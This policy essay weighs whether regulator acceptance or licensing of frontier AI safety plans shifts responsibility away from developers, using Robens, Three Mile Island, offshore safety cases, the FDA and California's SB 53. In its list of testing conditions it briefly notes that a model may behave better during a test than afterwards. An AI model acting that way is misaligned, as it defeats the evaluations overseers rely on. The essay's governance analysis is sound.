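# Whether regulator approval of safety plans weakens AI developers' own responsibility

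## Safety plans and the three things a regulator can do with them

A safety plan is a document in which a company says how it will find and control the serious risks it creates. Operators of oil platforms and chemical works have written such plans for decades. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, began writing them around 2023 and usually call them frontier safety frameworks.

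Governments must decide what a regulator should do with developers' safety plans. It can just receive them, insist on being satisfied with a plan before the company goes ahead, or make the whole activity depend on a permit. The choice matters because of an old worry, familiar from Britain's Robens report on workplace safety (1972), that once an official has approved a plan, the company will treat the risk as the official's problem. The opposing worry is that harm from frontier AI could be too large, and too hard to reverse, to leave the decision to the developer alone. People on both sides use "approval" (here, any official decision in favour of a plan) and "responsibility" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on which kind of approval and which kind of responsibility they mean.

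### What a frontier AI plan contains

The *Frontier Governance Framework* from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is a typical safety plan. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The plan addresses severe harms, which OpenAI defines to include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property losses, in a single incident.

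OpenAI defines tiers of capability for most of these risks so that testers can tell when a model has become more dangerous. In the cyber category, a Tier 1 model gives roughly as much help as public sources. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by running attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Tier 3 includes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human involved. Before release, OpenAI runs tests that stand in for these tiers, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. However, OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for manipulation, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

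Tiers matter only if they affect what a developer does. OpenAI fits its safeguards to a model's capability and how it is released, then assesses whether the residual risk (the risk that remains with those safeguards in place) is acceptable. If it is not, the company does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. It also records why it finds the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. This record resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use.

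Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties thresholds to safeguards more directly, in a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises filters on what such models will answer, access controls, continual attempts to break its own defences, and security against theft. But the table divides safeguards into two columns: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt but declines to commit to alone. A regulator reviewing the policy would first have to ask which column the company means to accept responsibility for.

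At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which describes the 2025 version of a companion document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, so the details may have changed. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could pass from research to internal use and another before public release, with a board committee overseeing the process, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A plan of this kind therefore already has a gatekeeper, a body whose consent a project needs before it starts, and that gatekeeper is the company itself.

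Such plans commit companies to rather little, according to the best available survey. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' plans against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores. Companies qualified major decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who held a veto. However, the scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Several of the plans have also changed since.

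### Filing, acceptance and licence

Three questions separate the ways in which a regulator can deal with a plan:

1. Must the regulator say yes before the company acts?
2. What is the regulator saying yes to?
3. What happens if the regulator stays silent?

Under a **filing-only model**, the company must write a plan and publish or submit it, but needs no official decision on it before acting. The company therefore has no approval to rely on, and the regulator's silence has no legal effect. For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets a developer publish its report on a new AI model at the moment of release, which leaves officials no time to object beforehand. AI law now follows the filing-only model in California, in the New York and Illinois frameworks that SB 53 inspired, and in the EU, where companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose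 AI send their plans to the EU's AI Office.

Under an **acceptance model**, a company may not start until a regulator accepts the company's own plan as an adequate account of how it will control its risks. Unless the legislature has provided otherwise, the company must wait for as long as the regulator doesn't respond, so a slow regulator can delay a careful company as easily as a careless one. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry works under this type of rule. No American or European law yet makes a frontier AI developer wait for a regulator to accept its plan, although Anthropic itself writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties determined which developers' safety arguments were adequate.

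This model depends on the distinction between accepting a plan and endorsing its contents. A regulator who accepts a plan finds that the company has a credible method: it has looked for the serious hazards, its tests could detect them, its safeguards depend on the test results, and named people have the authority to stop. A regulator who endorses the contents also vouches that the particular measures are the right ones, or that they are sufficient. For example, a regulator who accepts OpenAI's cyber tiers finds that OpenAI has a reasoned way of telling a Tier 2 model from a Tier 3 model and of acting on the difference. A regulator who endorses them also agrees that the line is in the right place and that the safeguards below it will work. If those safeguards then fail, the regulator who only accepted the plan can say that their adequacy was always the company's claim, while the one who endorsed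 it made that claim too.

The distinction is clear on paper but presumably harder to maintain in practice. Nobody can be satisfied with a method without having some opinion of its results, and an official who sends a plan back three times with comments on one safeguard has in effect helped to design that safeguard. A company may also take "accepted" to mean "safe", however the regulator words its letter.

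Under a **licence model**, the law forbids the activity to anyone without a permit, and the permit carries conditions and can be changed or withdrawn. The regulator approves the activity itself, on terms that it at least partly writes. The company's plan may be part of the application, and a condition may oblige the company to follow it, but the plan is no longer the only source of the company's obligations. If the regulator does not respond to an application, the company may not proceed. Once it has a permit, it can usually continue within the conditions until the permit expires, without hearing from the regulator again. Licensing of frontier AI remains a proposal in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, in which Representative Jayapal proposes federal charters that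 would need reapproval every ten years, with separate approval before the release of high-risk systems.

### The ground between the models

A law can fall between these three options. For example, a legislature could provide that a plan counts as accepted unless the regulator objects within sixty days. This resembles acceptance, but the company benefits if the regulator does nothing, so with an understaffed regulator it would amount to filing with a delay.

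A law can also move along the range by letting the regulator intervene later, without requiring the company to ask first. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under a draft that Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Either power may be formidable, but the official must notice the danger and make the first move, whereas under acceptance or licence the company must. This difference matters most when there is too little evidence to prove much either way.

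A law that requires developers to file safety plans, but not to get them approved, can still be enforced. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California Legislature analysis, a developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, or breaches its own framework. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

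The weak point is that the company writes the standard by which the state will judge it. A plan that says the developer "may consider" pausing is much harder to breach than one that promises to pause at a stated threshold, so a penalty for breach might encourage vaguer plans, at least where no official reviews their substance. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is also small, at $1 million per violation, after amendments cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law's duties for large developers begin at annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to them.

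Legislators can also add an independent verifier, a state-recognised private body that assesses a developer or its models. A verifier can be added to any of the three approaches. In a filing regime, it can check whether the company does what it published. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers regularly and report imminent risks of the gravest kinds within 72 hours. A regulator deciding whether to accept a plan could use the verifier's findings as evidence, and a licence could require regular assessments. Companies can arrange something similar themselves. At Anthropic, a trust with a role in the company's governance may request outside review of the company's risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers, though the reviewers have no state recognition.

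Adding a verifier changes who must consent to a release only if the company cannot proceed without a good report. The verifier is then a gatekeeper, and the three questions apply to it as they would to a ministry. If the company may still proceed after a bad report goes to the public or the regulator, it is still a filing regime.

### Three meanings of diluted responsibility

A company owns a risk when it must judge whether the risk is under control, act on that judgement, and answer for the outcome. The law usually places this burden on the company with the legal duty to control the risk, known as the duty holder. Critics who say that approval dilutes responsibility may mean that it weakens any of these three parts, and one can weaken without the others. For example, a company may see a danger clearly but do only what the regulator will pass. Another may do far more than was required and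 still gain legal protection from the approval, even if it never sought it.

**People in the company stop judging for themselves.** Engineers and managers who used to ask whether a model is safe begin to ask whether the regulator will accept the file. The evidence for this is inside organisations, in minutes, internal messages, interviews and testimony to inquiries after accidents. A researcher would want to know whether staff still look for hazards that the regulator's form doesn't cover, and whether anyone still stops projects that the regulator would have allowed. OpenAI reports that it held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards, although it didn't need an American regulator's consent to release it. This suggests that a company can go on judging under a filing regime, but it is a single case, reported by the company itself, and doesn't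 show whether the same people would have judged less carefully if a regulator had been approving their plans.

**The company does the minimum that will pass.** Minimal compliance means doing only what the regulator will pass, even where more care is plainly worthwhile. The evidence has to show that companies under approval take fewer worthwhile precautions, or cause more harm, than similar companies without it or than they themselves did before. A low standard of care in an approved company proves little if the standard was already low. In frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues found their median of 18%, and commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification, among companies whose plans no regulator had to approve. Anyone who blames approval for thin plans will have to show that plans became thinner than these already were.

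**The law lets the company pay less after harm.** Approval may support a compliance defence, a rule that meeting official requirements defeats or weakens a claim for damages. Or a federal scheme may displace state law, including state damages claims, which American lawyers call preemption. A researcher can find out whether such a rule exists from statutes, judgments and public settlements, without observing the company. Finding out whether the rule makes the company less careful requires the comparative evidence on conduct. The fines under SB 53 do not determine whether an injured person can recover damages, because a civil penalty for breaching a published plan goes to the state.

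## The case that approval moves responsibility from the company to the regulator

Critics of official approval argue that a company takes the most care over a risk when it can't leave that risk to anyone else. The best-known source for this view is *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the report of a British committee led by Lord Robens, a former minister who had gone on to run the National Coal Board. During the committee's two-year inquiry, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and about half a million were being injured.

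### Robens on rules and apathy

Britain had nine groups of safety statutes, with nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, covering everything from machine guards to the manufacture of felt hats. Seven inspectorates enforced them in England. The committee thought that having too much law was perhaps the system's most fundamental defect. It argued that people had learned to think of safety as detailed rules imposed by outsiders, and that this contributed to apathy, which it considered the most important single reason for accidents. It believed the primary responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

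The best evidence for this case came from building sites. In 1966, factory inspectors watched 140 sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 clearly involved a breach of regulations. The inspectors thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. A builder who obeyed every rule could therefore still have had most of the accidents.

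The committee proposed self-regulation within a legal framework, with fewer detailed regulations and more codes of practice. Employers would have to write down their safety policy and show it to inspectors on request, but would not need an inspector's approval. These policies were a distant forerunner of the plans that AI developers now publish. Inspectors would gain new powers to order an employer to fix a fault by a deadline or, where danger was imminent, to stop work at once. The committee wanted prosecutions only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, but with much higher fines.

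Trade unions instead blamed the state for enforcing its rules too weakly. They asked for more inspectors and larger fines, but the committee seems to have dismissed this quickly, according to the historian Chris Sirrs, quoted in Ashton's *Reflections on Robens* (2022). Some of the committee's own figures fit the unions' explanation. Factory inspectors made about 300,000 visits in 1970 and rarely found a workplace without breaches, yet they prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences. They visited one London asbestos firm many times over 15 years and apparently never asked a court to make it change its working conditions. Employers who seldom faced a penalty had a reason for apathy unrelated to the number of regulations.

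Robens also held his view before his committee had gathered its evidence. Ashton recounts that in a book published in June 1970, as the inquiry began, Robens complained that safety legislation kept managers focused on the law's minimum requirements. This charge of minimal compliance may well be right, but the inquiry did not set out to test it against the alternatives.

Britain's later record doesn't settle the matter either. Annual deaths at work have fallen to about a tenth of their level in the early 1970s, according to HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022), an article from a safety examination body that traces its origins to the Robens report. But many dangerous industries closed in those fifty years. The death rate in factories had also fallen under the older, rule-heavy system, by about three quarters between the first decade of the twentieth century and the 1960s. *Reclaiming health* (2011),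 a review for British ministers, found no general case for radical change to a system that places duties mainly on those who create risks. This suggests that such duties are workable, but it doesn't show what happens when a regulator also approves the company's plan.

### What Robens said about licensing

The Robens committee argued mostly about rules and gave approval only a few paragraphs. Many witnesses had urged it to extend licensing to a wide range of premises, processes and people, including every works manager in the country. The committee declined because it thought that criteria general enough to fit so many circumstances would seldom mean much, that the system would need a large staff, and that too much reliance on licensing "might tend to encourage" the idea that the licensing authority, rather than the company, had the main responsibility for control.

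The critics' case against approval depends on the last of these reasons. The committee worded it cautiously, was writing about mass licensing, and offered no evidence for it there. In the next paragraph, the committee recommended licensing for particularly hazardous materials and processes, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals. Elsewhere it asked for powers to require official approval before a company introduced a new type of installation using inherently flammable or explosive substances.

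Anyone who cites Robens against approval for frontier AI therefore has to explain why frontier AI is not one of his exceptions. SB 53 treats a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic, and a model that could contribute to one seems closer to a store of hazardous chemicals than to an ordinary factory.

The best reply draws on the committee's own view that licensing worked only where officials could define the circumstances closely. An inspector can measure the distance from a gas tank to the nearest houses, but OpenAI calls most of its own tiers for loss of control exploratory, and a regulator could hardly license against thresholds that the developer itself doesn't yet know how to define. This is a good argument against detailed licence conditions today, but a weaker one against any prior approval, because the committee wanted a power of prior approval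 for new types of installation, where officials would presumably have had little experience.

### Compliance and safety at Three Mile Island

Nuclear power provides a more direct test because American reactors needed a licence. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the industry had come to equate following the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency, with operating safely.

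One cause was that the NRC concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related". The power company assigned this label first, subject to the NRC's approval. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve was not labelled this way because a block valve behind it could close the line. The block valve was not labelled either, because the relief valve stood in front of it. Each exclusion looked reasonable if the other valve was getting attention, so neither valve got it. During the accident, the relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape.

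The control room staff's training had the same defect. According to Time's *Energy*, it met the NRC's regulations, but the commission considered those standards shallow and inadequate for responding to the accident. A manager who asked only whether the training complied would have missed the defect.

The most literal transfer of responsibility involved problems common to many reactors. The Kemeny Commission explained that once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had labelled an issue "generic", an individual plant did not have to resolve it before getting a licence. The Kemeny Commission did not object to this in principle, provided that somebody resolved the issue promptly, but it found that the label could be a convenient way to postpone a difficult decision. In such cases, licensing relieved the company of a problem without ensuring that the regulator dealt with it.

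These findings show that a licensed industry can lose sight of safety, but not how much licensing was to blame. The President's Commission also thought that the vast body of NRC regulations led the industry to focus on meeting them, so the effects of licensing are difficult to separate from those of having so many rules. The commission studied one accident and had no comparable unlicensed reactor industry to examine. Its remedy also differed from that of Robens, as it wanted a new agency to prescribe strict standards and the industry to set and police higher standards of its own.

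### How approval could displace the company's judgement

Robens and Kemeny describe a result, which is that people attend to the regulator instead of the danger. An imaginary AI developer shows how approval might produce it. Suppose the developer needs a regulator to accept its plan, which says that it will run certain tests of each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and add safeguards if the model scores above a stated level. A critic of approval would expect something like this to happen:

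1. The developer's staff write the plan for the official who will assess it. They pick tests that are easy to explain and defend, even if other tests would be more likely to reveal a problem.
2. Acceptance becomes the finishing line. When the letter arrives, managers congratulate the team and move its best people to other work.
3. An engineer comes to suspect that the tests underestimate the newest model. Her manager tells her that the plan has passed.
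4. Her doubts reach the regulator. Officials hesitate to call the tests inadequate, because they accepted them and would be criticising their own decision.
5. The developer could adopt better tests, but a change would reopen the file and might delay the release, so it keeps the old ones.

When the developer relies on the regulator's acceptance and the regulator relies on the developer's tests, nobody is exercising the judgement needed to control the risk, even though the developer still has the legal duty to control it.

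**Writing for the assessor** can happen whenever a plan's reader has power over the company, even if no formal approval is required. In the early 1990s, British law began to require offshore oil operators to get a regulator's acceptance of a safety case for every installation. According to Allison (1995), then the regulator's head of offshore safety, in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, each operator first submitted one exemplary safety case so that the two sides could settle general issues and set a pattern for the others. This was a sensible way to save time with 216 safety cases to assess before a legal deadline, but it also showed operators what would pass. The problem remains under a filing regime, because a developer that faces penalties for breaching its own published plan has reason to write it with the state's lawyers in mind.

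Approval gives a company a clearer point at which to consider its safety work finished, because a formal decision has a date. A detailed rulebook can have a weaker form of this effect, since a company can complete a checklist and stop thinking, as the training at Three Mile Island illustrates. But rules continue to apply every day, while a company may come to see approval as a past event. A regulator could reduce this effect by reviewing the plan regularly, or whenever a model becomes much more capable.

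Managers can silence doubters under either a rulebook or an approval system, but an approval gives them an answer that is harder for a junior engineer to dispute. They can say that outside experts examined this very plan and were satisfied, rather than just that the company complies with the rules. Inquiries into accidents such as Montara and Fukushima are the natural place to look for evidence of such conversations.

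Responsibility can also shift inside a company, without a regulator. The Robens committee noticed that when the law obliged a firm to appoint a safety officer, other people sometimes behaved as though they had less responsibility. An AI developer's internal safety group might have this effect on the engineers around it. So critics of regulator approval can't assume that a company without it will keep responsibility with the people who should have it.

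**A regulator's reluctance to find fault** depends much more on approval. An inspector who has only checked a factory against general rules has not endorsed the owner's way of running it, and can criticise it without embarrassment. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences. The commission saw no evidence that anyone had systematically considered improvements to older plants before the accident. This fits the critic's prediction, but the commission itself blamed an attitude inherited from the NRC's predecessor, and the expense of altering a finished reactor would make any regulator hesitate.

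Approval discourages companies from changing their safety plans only if it applies to a particular plan and significant changes need a new decision. Discouraging changes could be especially harmful in AI, where developers presumably change their models and tests much more often than a power company rebuilds a reactor. A regulator might reduce this problem by letting companies strengthen safeguards without new approval, though it would then have to decide what counts as strengthening.

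Rulebooks can also obstruct improvements by requiring outdated methods. Allison reports that Lord Cullen, who investigated the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, warned that prescriptive rules could put compliance ahead of wider safety and discourage sound innovation. Yet the regime that followed his inquiry required operators to get a regulator's acceptance. Its designers apparently thought that detailed prescription was the greater danger, and that operators could keep thinking for themselves under an acceptance model.

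The argument is therefore strongest against approval that endorses the details of a plan and then makes them hard to change. It is much weaker against a regulator who asks whether the company has a credible method and leaves the details open. A detailed rulebook with no approval stage could easily displace more of the company's judgement than this lighter form of approval.

### From liability to "trust but verify"

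California's debates about AI have included both halves of this argument. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt comprehensive safety protocols before training them. A new state board would have issued guidance and set standards for audits, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill.

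In a July 2024 letter to the legislature about SB 1047, Anthropic preferred that the state hold companies liable for outcomes rather than enforce precautions before any harm had occurred. The argument above gives a reason for this preference. Officials who punish a company for poor precautions must first decide which precautions are good enough, and companies then aim for that standard. If a company is liable only for outcomes, no official tells it that its precautions are sufficient, so it has to keep asking whether its model is safe.

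But liability does little to deter a developer that thinks a catastrophe would bankrupt it anyway, or that nobody could trace the harm to its model. It also applies only after the harm has happened. Anthropic, which the bill might have regulated, had an interest in the outcome, and the letter is no longer a guide to its position. By 2026 the company was circulating a draft bill that would let the federal government go to court before a catastrophe.

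Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a working group, whose "trust but verify" approach the legislature largely followed in SB 53. Singer and colleagues explain the approach as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions because they have much of the relevant expertise, and it requires them to disclose evidence that can help the state write better policy.

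If officials know less about a model than its developer does, their approval could shift responsibility to the party less able to exercise it. The company would relax because experts had looked at its plan, even though those experts had depended on the company to tell them what to look for. This argument about knowledge and Robens' argument about attitudes are stronger together.

However, the legislature relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but the law prescribes no particular standard. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also allowed developers to withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public and send the state confidential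 summaries instead. The evidence meant to justify this approach may therefore be rather thin, especially when published plans are as vague as Stelling and colleagues found.

The rationale also doesn't rule out approval later, since a regulator that learns enough from several years of filings may become competent to judge a plan. Singer and colleagues don't want regulation to stop at SB 53, and they expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its release. On this reading, filing helps the state learn, and a permanent objection to approval would have to rest on the claim about attitudes.

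### The people outside the factory

Robens assumed that the people in danger would be inside the workplace. Workers could see a hazard every day, had an obvious reason to care about it, and could complain to somebody who knew them. The Robens committee wanted the law to require employers to consult their workers, and thought elected safety representatives should be able to inspect the workplace and talk to government inspectors. Coal miners already had such representatives, who carried out more than 5,500 inspections in 1970.

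Even there, goodwill was not enough. The committee admitted that its general duty to consult was not strictly enforceable. Regulations under the 1974 Act that followed the report went further and gave union-appointed safety representatives rights and functions, according to *How Real is Worker Involvement in Health and Safety?*. British self-regulation came to include legal powers for at least some of the people the employer put at risk.

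The public has no similar role in a frontier AI company. A patient whose hospital shuts down in an AI-assisted cyberattack has never met the developer's engineers and could not have asked to see their tests. Even if she had read the company's safety plan, she could not have made the company improve it.

This is a serious objection to applying Robens to AI, and the committee partly anticipated it. It complained that officials treated workplace safety as separate from public safety. Inspectors had assured the committee that rules protecting workers would generally protect the neighbours too, but it was not convinced. One of its examples was the 1966 collapse of a colliery tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan. Robens was chairman of the Coal Board at the time, and Ashton notes that the disaster tribunal was highly critical of him. His committee proposed direct state controls, including licences,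 for industrial dangers on that scale, under a specialist unit of inspectors.

SB 53 gives a developer's staff limited means to act on the public's behalf. A defender of self-regulation might argue that staff can stand in for the public because they understand the technology and would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. The law forbids retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on the company's response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lawmakers removed contractors from them. Employees who report a danger also have no power to delay a release. Members of the public can report safety incidents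 to the state, but only after they happen.

A better answer is to give someone the power to object on the public's behalf without requiring them to approve anything. Robens' proposed prohibition notices worked this way. An inspector who saw imminent danger could stop a process immediately, and the stop would remain in force while the employer challenged it in court. The employer could not say that the inspector had approved the process, and the inspector had no earlier approval to defend. A regulator of frontier AI could have the same power, along with access to developers' models and staff, while the plan stayed entirely the company's own. SB 53, which provides for reports and civil penalties, gives much less power than this.

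This seems to be the most defensible form of the case against approval. On this view, the state should still protect people who have no voice in the company, but without vouching for the company's plan in advance. Its weakness is that the inspector has to recognise the danger in time. A factory inspector who missed an unguarded machine in March could still have it fenced in April, but a developer cannot get back the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

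## The case that frontier AI needs a regulator's permission

People who want prior permission for frontier AI think an inspector may notice a danger too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed version of this case. It argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and that governments might need to license the deployment of the most dangerous models, and possibly their development. The paper's 24 contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributing did not mean endorsing every claim.

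### The premises

The case for requiring a regulator's permission starts with the risk of irreversible harm. According to Anderljung and colleagues, dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and a model can spread quickly through theft, leaks or open publication. A developer may therefore discover what its model can do only after other people have copies. Stelling and colleagues add that older high-risk industries became safer by learning from accidents, which is a poor method if the first accident could be global or permanent.

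This premise applies to some models and harms more than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. OpenAI, for example, has a system that can halt its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. But a company can't switch off a stolen copy, or take back instructions for building a weapon once its model has given them to someone.

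The threat of damages or fines is also a weak deterrent. A developer may be unable to pay damages for a catastrophe, and fines can be too small to deter it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes fines as an expense that rich technology firms budget for each year, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy its regulator can't sell the drug.

A company that wants to wait may lose ground to competitors by doing so. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that common standards would stop the more careful companies from falling behind. Requiring a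 regulator's permission could do this by making every developer wait at the same point, although a national regulator couldn't make developers abroad wait.

The developer collects the revenue from an early release, while people outside the company bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Even a well-informed and well-meaning company will therefore tend to accept more risk than those people would choose. This is a reason to have somebody weigh the public's interests, but it doesn't show that a regulator will weigh them well. The public also loses when an official delays a useful model, and officials probably get more blame for permitting a disaster than for delaying a benefit.

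Finally, supporters of permission want the burden of proof to fall on the developer, which holds most of the evidence about a model's dangers. Officials who have to go to court to stop a model must find that evidence themselves. A developer that must show its model is safe enough has a reason to produce evidence rather than avoid it. Britain's offshore operators have had to show this for their installations since Lord Cullen's inquiry.

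These premises make a much stronger case together than separately. If a harm were reversible, an inspector could order a company to reverse it. If the company could pay for all the harm it caused, the threat of liability might make it careful enough. If its rivals also waited, or its own people bore the risk, it might wait voluntarily. Supporters of requiring permission think frontier AI is unusual because none of these protections is reliable.

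### What a veto adds to testing

Needing permission can change what a company does long before the regulator decides. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain how in *An FDA for AI?*, using the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

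The regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, so the firm runs more tests and stays closer to the regulator's preferred methods. Most of the cost comes from the tests rather than the decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to be in good standing with the regulator when they next apply. AI developers depend on a stream of new models, so they seem to have the same incentive.

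This complicates the charge that approval leads to minimal compliance. Suppose a developer would run ten tests on a new model if left alone, but a regulator demands thirty, and the developer runs exactly thirty. It is doing the minimum, as Robens might have predicted, but it is also running three times as many tests as it otherwise would have. The public is worse off mainly if the regulator's thirty tests miss a danger that the developer would have found out of its own curiosity.

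Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that frontier AI should have its own FDA. They warn that drug regulation depends on conditions that AI may not yet meet:

- **A clear product.** A drug is one molecule, but other companies can alter an AI model by training it further or building software around it, and it is hard to say when the result counts as new.
- **Known dangers.** Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it will. AI testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same defect, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
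- **Visible conduct.** American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while AI developers face nothing like this degree of oversight. A model may also behave better during a test than it does afterwards.

A supporter of permission could reply that ignorance about the dangers is a reason to make developers wait. This is true up to a point, but no developer can prove what nobody knows how to measure. The permission rule becomes a ban if the regulator demands such proof, and approval means little if the regulator settles for much less. The case for requiring permission therefore depends heavily on having tests that can tell which models should go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that AI will meet their conditions later, as testing improves and if a few large companies continue to dominate the industry.

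Even the FDA seems to lose influence over companies once it has approved their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. This supports the critics' fear that companies treat approval as the end of their safety work. One remedy would be to require companies to ask for permission at several points.

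### Permission in stages

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished between a licence to deploy a model widely and a licence to develop one. They doubted that deployment licences would be enough, because thieves could steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before then. They gave two American precedents for earlier control. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

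They considered licensing justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023, and they warned that premature rules could reflect a poor understanding of the technology and then become hard to change.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could move towards permission gradually:

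1. Developers notify the government before very large training runs.
2. They submit a structured case that the planned run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, security and testing.
3. A regulator must approve the run before it starts.

Belfield proposes a similar progression for release, from sharing test results to needing authorisation based on independent tests. The rules would apply to training runs above a threshold of computing power, which was 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments could enforce the rules by denying large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

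This approach would give officials some experience of judging safety cases before they had a veto. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation, also recommends steps for governments to take before they apply such a regime to frontier models. The main weakness of Belfield's scheme is its assumption that the most capable models will keep needing enormous training runs. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or methods of spreading training across many sites, would make the scheme much less attractive.

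Public calls for licensing are at least as old as these proposals. By 2023 Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, was calling for a licensing regime with guarantees of security before deployment. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that found 70% support. In 2026 Representative Jayapal made a similar proposal, for federal charters.

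Some critics think the United States already has something close to a gatekeeper. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that developers had withheld and re-released models under a White House evaluation process, and that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A supporter of licensing could accept this complaint and conclude that a statute should set the standards. But the complaint is also a reason to worry that officials with the power to delay models may use it before they have agreed on what they are looking for.

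### OpenAI's call for safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI, a leading developer, accepted part of the argument. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into full safety cases, but only as a long-term aim, because it thinks matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard for AI.

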